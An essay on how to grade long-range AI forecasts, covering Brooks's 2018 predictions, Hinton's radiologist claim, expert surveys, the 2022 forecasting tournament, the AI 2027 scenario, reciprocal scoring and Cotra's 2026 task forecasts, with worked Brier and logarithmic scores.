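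Brooks made an unusually careful set of such forecasts on 1 January 2018. He gave most of them a "no earlier than" date and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that they held up "pretty well" but were a little too optimistic overall. He reports in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that only 19 remained open by the summer of 2026, after he had judged seven before their dates. The table compares his verdicts on five of them with grades based on the original wording.

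| Forecast | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's verdict | Grade on the original wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Right: language models, in 2023 | Unfulfilled so far |
| A talking assistant with long-term context and no obvious repetition | Laboratory no earlier than 2023, in use in 2025 | Too optimistic | Depends how much memory "long term context" requires |
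| A robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | In use no earlier than 2028 | Right, judged early | Very probably right |
| A driverless taxi between any two addresses in part of a major US city | No earlier than 2032 | The promised technology has not arrived | Wrong if "driverless" means nobody at the wheel |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | No earlier than 2027 | Right, judged early | Very probably right: under 8.5% in 2025 |

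The first row matters most for neural networks. Brooks was right that something big would arrive in 2023 and that its key paper already existed, though he admits he had no idea it would be language models. But he forecast something *beyond* deep learning, implying that deep learning would give way to something else. Instead, deep learning grew. Language models are a form of it, and Brooks himself says they are built on top of such networks, with many more layers.

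The taxi forecast shows how a "no earlier than" date can fail. By 2024, eight years before Brooks's date, Waymo was carrying the public between addresses in San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat. Brooks has a separate label, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like the promised one but aren't. He applies it to Waymo because remote staff can give the cars commands when they get stuck. This does differ from what companies had promised, but he added the label only after such services were running. He agreed to count services like Waymo's for another forecast, that fifty cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028, and still expects to be right. A grader should apply the same definition to both forecasts.

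A "no earlier than" forecast also gets full marks no matter how late the event happens. Brooks now thinks his dates for people on Mars, 2032 and 2036, were wildly optimistic, but he still expects to mark them "not wrong". He has the best claim to credit where other people publicly forecast the opposite. Some took offence in 2018 at his pessimism about electric cars, and his forecast was clearly better than theirs, but it shows no skill against a baseline of no change.

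### Hinton on radiologists

Advocates of neural networks have failed on this kind of question too. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Five years later hospitals still relied on radiologists, and the profession still existed when the ten years ended in November 2026. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. If "completely obvious" meant 95%, Hinton's Brier penalty for the five-year forecast is 0.90. He has since said that he meant only reading images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Even for reading images, the evidence favours radiologists working with AI more than AI replacing them. In a Swedish trial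 with over 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI found more breast cancers with 44% less reading work.

Brooks has a good explanation for errors like this one. He says people often assume that research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and changes to the whole economy all move at the same speed, when their speeds are very different. Hinton knew better than almost anyone how fast networks were improving at recognising images, but he knew much less about hospitals, where radiologists also talk to other doctors, perform procedures and take legal responsibility. Brooks made the opposite mistake in 1988, when his experience of fashions in industry was little help in predicting what networks would eventually learn.

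### What anyone could have known before 2012

A wrong forecast can still have been reasonable at the time. In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, Gwern Branwen asks whether he and nearly everyone else were wrong to ignore connectionism or just unlucky. He usually trusts graphs of trends, but he could not recall any graph of connectionist performance that he should have believed.

He thinks the method's strengths kept such evidence from appearing. When computers are weak and data scarce, a researcher can always get better results by building in human knowledge. A general method that has to learn everything therefore does worst at first. Money and talent go to other methods, so it continues to look useless.

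Two invented programs show how this works. The hand-built one starts with an error of 30%, and the network starts at 60%. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the hand-built program's error by a twentieth and the network's by a fifth.

| Compute | Hand-built program's error | Network's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 100 | 27% | 38% |
| 10,000 | 24% | 25% |
| 1,000,000 | 22% | 16% |

If a fixed budget buys ten times as much compute every five years, the network stays behind for about 20 years. Anyone who compared the two programs at a single moment in that period would fund the wrong one. They could avoid this mistake by comparing rates of improvement, but measuring those rates requires several expensive runs of the method that is behind. Branwen describes a similar problem in the search for techniques. Good ones could have produced impressive demonstrations on the supercomputers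 of the time, but finding them would have taken many failed experiments on the same machines. The search became practical only when a single graphics card was enough to run the experiments.

He concludes that no plausible change to history would have brought deep learning forward by decades, even if someone had invented backpropagation in the 1950s. This goes too far. Papert, who had every reason to belittle the networks of the 1980s, wrote that people could easily have run the same demonstrations in 1970. In the online discussion of *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay by Liu, one participant estimates that TD-Gammon, a network from the early 1990s that played backgammon at close to the level of the best players, took about 2 × 10¹³ operations to train. The participant assumes far too low a price for computing in 1970. Even so, the fastest computer of that year, which cost about $5 million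 and managed roughly 10⁷ operations per second, could have trained it in

2 × 10¹³ / 10⁷ = 2 × 10⁶ seconds

or a little over three weeks. That would have been extravagant but possible. Another participant, a computer engineer, replies that small hand-written programs were a far better use of expensive hardware, since a network has to consult every weight for every answer. Both can be right. Earlier experiments might have kept more people working on networks, but backgammon would not have told anyone that the same approach could master language.

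The sceptics could reply to Branwen that the evidence before 2012 did not justify confidence in neural networks, whatever the reason it was lacking. Branwen largely accepts this. Connectionists could point to the brain, but their networks were crude imitations of it, and promises about future computers sounded like wishful thinking. People who trusted enthusiasts' promises that their methods would work later would also have backed many methods that never did.

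But weak evidence does not justify confident dismissal either. Networks were reading cheques in the 1990s, and by 2011 they were winning contests in handwriting and traffic-sign recognition, so confident dismissal became harder to justify each year. Suppose two people in 1995 doubted that networks would become the leading approach to AI by 2026, with one giving it a 20% chance and the other 2%. Their logarithmic scores are −1.61 and −3.91. Given the same evidence, the 20% forecast was reasonably cautious, while the 2% forecast was badly overconfident.

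Hindsight bias makes it hard to judge either side. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told how it ended thought that ending had been more likely than people who weren't told, even when the ending was false. The success of deep learning similarly makes the sceptics of 1988 seem to have missed something obvious. Hindsight can also make Branwen's trap look inescapable, because a story in which networks had to fail until 2012 fits what happened, and that story excuses nearly everyone who missed the change, including Branwen.

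People also misremember their own forecasts as better than they were, so Armstrong and colleagues advise graders to use only what the forecaster wrote at the time. Under that rule, graders cannot credit Dreyfus's later claim that he had never called AI impossible, or Hinton's later explanation that he had meant only images. The rule helps Minsky and Papert, because their 1969 text expresses a doubt about their own conjecture that most retellings leave out.

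## Judging a forecast before its date arrives

Moravec's 1988 forecast that machines would overtake people may not reach its date until 2038. A grade given then will be no use to anyone who had to decide in 1990 which research to fund. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the same problem with forecasts of human extinction, where feedback comes slowly and it is hard to find anything measurable today that can stand in for the outcome.

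Until the event happens, a provisional score for a censored forecast favours whoever thought the event least likely. Forecasters can allow earlier checks by naming intermediate milestones that should come first if their forecast is right, or by describing the whole path year by year. If nothing measurable will happen for decades, a grader can score forecasters on how well they predict the estimates of another skilled group, a method called reciprocal scoring.

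### When a milestone is evidence about the endpoint

A milestone tests a long-range forecast only if people who disagree about the endpoint also disagree about how likely the milestone is. Suppose one forecaster expects human-level AI around 2030, another expects it around 2060, and a grader trusts them equally. If the first gave a milestone an 80% chance of happening by now and the second gave it 20%, its arrival multiplies the odds favouring the first by four, and the grader's trust in the first should rise from 50% to 80%. If they gave it 80% and 70%, that trust should rise only to 53%.

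Many real disputes are closer to the second case. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, who expects AGI to take decades. They disagree on a crucial point, which is how strongly a high benchmark score indicates progress towards AGI. Both could expect the same scores next year, so the scores would not settle the argument.

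If a forecaster names no intermediate milestones, other people have to supply them. Anthropic forecast powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at only about 6%. It gave Anthropic some credit for making a forecast at all, said it would have been better to make intermediate ones too, and described what the time up to 2027 would have to look like for the forecast to succeed.

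### The expert surveys of 2016 and 2022

In 2016 Katja Grace and her colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach each of 32 milestones. Scott Alexander graded the median answers in Asterisk in 2023 and found six dates too early and six too late. The researchers had expected a machine to write a good high school history essay in 2023, which was exactly right. Only one milestone, beating the best people at the video game Angry Birds, had missed their 90% range.

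The even split between early and late is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because in 2023 a milestone with a median of 2026 could already have arrived early but could not yet be late. A fairer check starts with the 11 milestones whose median dates had passed by 2023. Five of them had arrived, all within about a year of the date. If the medians were accurate, roughly half or somewhat more should have arrived. Of the other 21, six had arrived four or five years early.

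Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording and mostly new respondents, and this time the forecasts did badly. Nine milestones arrived, all before their median dates, and eight of them fell outside the researchers' 90% range. Some had already happened when the researchers answered. A program had beaten professional poker players in 2019, but the 2022 median for this milestone was 2027. ChatGPT met five more milestones about three months after the survey, though the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years.

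Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable, regardless of when they were asked. Between the two surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later, about half of the six years that had passed. Answers of "five to ten years" happened to fit in 2016 but not in 2022, so anyone who had graded only the first survey would have trusted the second far too much.

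The largest error has appeared since Alexander's article. The 2016 median for proving new theorems as difficult as those in top mathematics journals was 2066, and the 2022 median was 2037. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis met that standard in November 2026, 40 years before the first date and 11 years before the second, although Alpöge steered the work. Nine other milestones that were open in 2023, including assembling any Lego set and outrunning the best people over five kilometres, had a 2016 median of 2026, so a full regrading is now due.

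The survey's final date would have been unreliable even if its milestones had been accurate. Grace meant two of the questions to describe the same thing, but respondents put machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people in 2061, while their median date for automating every occupation was 2138.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute designed a contest partly to find out whether short-range forecasting skill is linked to long-range views. From June to October 2022 it gathered 169 people. Roughly half were experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and the others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in short-range contests. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions within their own group, and then joined a team from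 the other group and forecast again. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions due in 2024 and 2030.

Forecasting in the tournament closed a month before ChatGPT came out. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI systems later achieved.

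| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Participants made the opposite mistake about clean energy, overestimating progress. In 2024 machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, but the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

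Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. The median of all the participants' forecasts did much better than a typical participant and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

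The Forecasting Research Institute did well with a trend of its own. In October 2025 it extrapolated a linear trend in the accuracy of AI models on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting skill, and estimated that they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* a few months before the central date.

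### One-year forecasts for 2025

The 421 respondents to the survey Epoch AI reviewed also did best where they had a recent trend to follow. The table adds a skill score, which compares their forecasts with a baseline of no change from the starting values. Those values include the results of o3, a model that OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | End of 2025 | Skill |
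|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 |
| Cybench, computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | −6.9 |

By the same measure, the FrontierMath forecast scores 0.96 and the revenue forecast 0.44. The high scores slightly overstate the forecasters' skill, because a forecast of "no change" is easy to beat on benchmarks that companies are working hard to improve.

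Two of the questions show how the measure used to score a forecast can fail. The survey's starting figure for revenue, $4.7 billion, used a number for OpenAI from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Anyone who applied the correct growth rate to the starting figure would still have forecast too little revenue. The other question asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of how dangerously persuasive its models were. OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025, so nobody could grade the answers.

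### Grading a path: "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story in stages, with numbers, so readers could compare it with events as they happened. In the story, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent around the end of that year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues chose 2027 because they thought it was the most likely single year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

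Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 portion of its scenario, AI 2027. For each numerical prediction, it calculated how fast reality had moved compared with the scenario, so 1 meant on pace and 0.5 meant half as fast. Averaged by category, the result was about 0.65. Most of the predictions without numbers seemed to be on pace, but the group was grading its own work, and it admitted that one passage was already true when published.

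A pace can be turned into new dates. The story's takeover of research begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At 0.65 of the pace these become

21 / 0.65 = 32 months and 33 / 0.65 = 51 months

or late 2027 and mid-2029. The weighting matters, however. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about compute, and the median of all 15 was 0.84, which would move the end to mid-2028. The group preferred the category averages because it saw compute as a poor guide to how capable the models were.

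By November 2026 the same group thought that events were ahead of the story. Researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level that the story reaches five months later.

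So the path was running a third too slow in one grading and early in the next. Part of this change is real acceleration, but the two gradings also used different measures. The first averaged many indicators, while the second relied on a single estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. Because a grade depends on which indicators the grader follows, the forecaster should choose them beforehand.

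### Does accuracy over three years predict accuracy over twenty?

Nobody knows whether people who forecast AI accurately at short range also do so at long range, because almost no one has made both kinds of forecast and had both graded. The tournament's organisers compared participants' short-range accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100 and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate people did not favour any one view of the long-range risks, so their record cannot be used to choose between those views. Short-range skill may still help at long range, but no one can check until the outcomes are known, decades from now.

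The best long-range evidence remains Tetlock's 25-year forecasts on slower-moving subjects than AI, where expertise helped with nuclear proliferation but not with borders.

One useful case is a 2021 blog post in which Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, described the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written in 2025, calls the post almost entirely right but lists a few misses. American limits on chip exports and an AI that beat people at the board game Diplomacy both came earlier than he had said, and a wave of AI propaganda never came. Alexander, who made this assessment, had joined Kokotajlo's project by then and did not compare the forecast with a baseline. Still, the post came out before ChatGPT, when few people were describing anything similar.

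His later forecasts were unstable despite that record. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their forecasts little in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and felt somewhat more confident. But even Kokotajlo's model, the group's most aggressive, then gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR's report implied three months later. If that estimate of the acceleration is right, his logarithmic score for it is below −3.2.

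A grader can still give short-range accuracy some weight, in proportion to how closely it tracks long-range accuracy. If the correlation between the two were 0.3, someone two standard deviations above average at short range should be expected to be

0.3 × 2 = 0.6

standard deviations above average at long range, which is better than about 73% of people. If the correlation is zero, the record adds nothing. The 0.3 is invented, and the tournament's next results, due in 2030, will give the first real hint of the true figure. They will also have a limit. One of the questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave 1% and experts 9%. A single answer will reward everyone on one side of that question, whether they reasoned well or not.

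### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method that gives forecasters a result at once. It divides people with strong records into two separate teams and pays each person according to how close their forecast comes to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to look hard for the truth, the best way to match its median is to look hard too.

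Their model makes the assumption behind this explicit. Let θ be the true answer, s the forecaster's own estimate after doing some research, and f̄ the average of everyone's forecasts. If the forecaster puts weight α on being right and the prize puts weight π on matching the others, the best forecast is

f = (α E[θ | s] + π E[f̄ | s]) / (α + π)

where E[· | s] means "what the forecaster expects, given s". If everyone's research is right on average and their errors are independent, both expectations equal s, so people do best by reporting what they found.

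Karger and his colleagues describe several ways this can go wrong. Forecasters may expect the other team to be biased and copy the bias. They may leave out something they know because the others probably don't know it. They may all settle on a lazy answer, such as zero deaths from pandemics in the next century, and win the prize for agreeing. Friends on opposite teams may cheat. Large teams partly solve the second problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

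A June 2021 experiment tested the method on 1,284 people, who answered ten questions about such things as Covid cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of that month. One group competed for prizes under a Brier score. Another, the reciprocal group, competed to match the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. A control group knew that accuracy would not affect its reward. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the controls. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each forecast, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group, scoring −0.51 against −0.61.

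So reciprocal scoring can make people try about as hard as scoring against real outcomes does. But these outcomes were less than four weeks away, and the panel was good at such questions, so the experiment cannot show that a panel knows anything about the world in twenty years.

For neural networks, the most important weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it can reward an error everyone shares. If all the forecasters' research is wrong in the same direction, they will agree with one another and win prizes for wrong forecasts. Suppose that in 2022 someone answering the Olympiad question privately gave AI a 30% chance of a gold-medal score by July 2025. Under reciprocal scoring against the superforecasters, that person would have done best to say 2.3%. That answer would have raised their Brier penalty after the event from 0.49 to 0.95. A researcher in 1980 who was paid to predict what leading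 colleagues thought of neural networks would have had a similar reason to hide a belief in them.

Reciprocal scores are therefore good evidence of effort and of what informed people currently think. They are weakest for judging a forecaster like Legg in 2009, whose claim to credit is that he disagreed with most informed people at the time.

### Writing a forecast for a future grader

Most of the disputes over Kurzweil, Heinlein and Moravec could have been avoided with a page of notes made at the time. Someone who publishes a long-range forecast today should record:

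- the event, described so that a stranger could recognise it, and the current value of anything measured
- who will check it, using which evidence, and what to use if that evidence disappears
- a probability for each year or each deadline, including the chance that it never happens
- the reasons, with the date that each one implies
- the conditions under which the forecast applies
- what would change the forecaster's mind, and by how much.

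Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report underestimated algorithmic progress, came close to this in January 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. In each of five fields, she named a task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one that she put at about 20%. She was too cautious if AI manages most of the hard tasks, and too bold if it fails at most of the easy ones. In *Hurtling through 2026*, an August 2026 post on the same blog, she scored all ten early with help from two AI models.

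| Field | 80% task | In August | 20% task | In August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party for 20 | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
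| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a ten-hour game as good as a named favourite | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Disputed |

Four of the ten were open to argument: the party, the short film, the visual novel and the paper. If all four count as failures, her average Brier penalty is

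(2 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.64 + 5 × 0.04) / 10 = 0.22

and if all four count as successes it is 0.10. A well-calibrated forecaster who used only 80% and 20% would expect 0.16, and someone who said 50% every time would get 0.25. The score will be final only when the year ends.

The dispute over mathematics came from the word "paper" in Cotra's forecast. AI agents had proved more than a dozen open results by August, but several people told her that the agents could not explain their work well enough to write a paper. She had been thinking mostly of the mathematics when she chose the word. Her wording for Slay the Spire 2 changed between January and August. In August she described the standard as a top player with 50 hours of practice, a figure that the January version did not include. The change did not affect the result, because no AI came close, but a grader should use the January wording.

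Cotra also thinks she set the two video tasks too close together, and that easily specified tasks tend to be easier for AI. Overall, she judged milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. She did not automatically raise her probabilities for the extreme outcomes in the same post, such as a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year. This is reasonable, because an AI's ability to beat Pokémon is weak evidence about whether a company could do without its researchers.

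Cotra's other January forecast became hard to score within weeks. METR measures the length of programming task, in hours of a human expert's time, that an AI completes half the time. Cotra expected the record to rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of 2026. In February a new model reached about 12 hours, but the 95% range ran from 5.3 to 66 because METR had almost run out of tasks hard enough to test it. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December but doubted that METR, where she now works, could measure it. A forecaster can avoid this problem by naming a second measure in advance. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* revisits another prediction by its author, that AI could handle tasks about four times as long when the results were easy to check. The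 estimate came out at about 20 times, so the author knew exactly which number to correct.

The AI Futures Project's November revision is strongest in explaining its reasons. Its main milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. The revision gives a date for each method. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, and extending staff members' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The group's full model, limited to runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. A later grader can see which method came closest, but several methods use the same evidence from Anthropic, so their successes should not be counted as independent.

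The event will be hard to check because no company is likely to dismiss its researchers to find out whether it needs them. A grader will have to rely on the judgement of insiders. Outsiders could not fully check even the evidence behind the revision. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important data from METR's report as proprietary. A forecaster who cannot publish evidence yet could give it to someone who will release it on a fixed date.

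All the authors say that the superhuman researcher will "likely" arrive in 2027, provided there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also urge companies to slow down. If companies do so a little, the authors could say that the condition had failed, and their critics could say that it had not. It would be safer to define a slowdown now and to publish an unconditional forecast as well. Suppose that someone gives the milestone a 60% chance without a slowdown and 5% with one, and thinks a slowdown 25% likely. The unconditional probability is

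0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 5% = 46%

and a grader can score that whatever the companies do.

The authors' probabilities that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything by the end of 2027 range from 35% to 65%. If it has not done so by then, the Brier penalty will be 0.12 for the lowest forecast and 0.42 for the highest, so each forecast should be recorded under its author's name.

Forecasters can also commit in advance to how they will revise. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. A forecaster at 60% is consistent if they expect to be at either 80% or 40% next summer, with equal chances, but should move now if they are already fairly sure they will be at 80% by then. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi argues that people who changed their forecasts after METR's report should have made much of that change months earlier, based on what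 the companies were already saying. He puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

It is also possible to work out now how much trust these forecasters should lose if 2027 passes quietly. In thezvi's *AI #194*, he compares it to the credibility that the election forecaster Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016, after he had given Donald Trump a real chance and others had put Clinton at 99%. Suppose a reader trusts two forecasters equally, one who gives the superhuman researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 and one who gives it 10%. If it does not arrive, the reader's trust in the first should fall from 50% to

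0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9) = 31%

and if it does arrive, it should rise to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or 86%.
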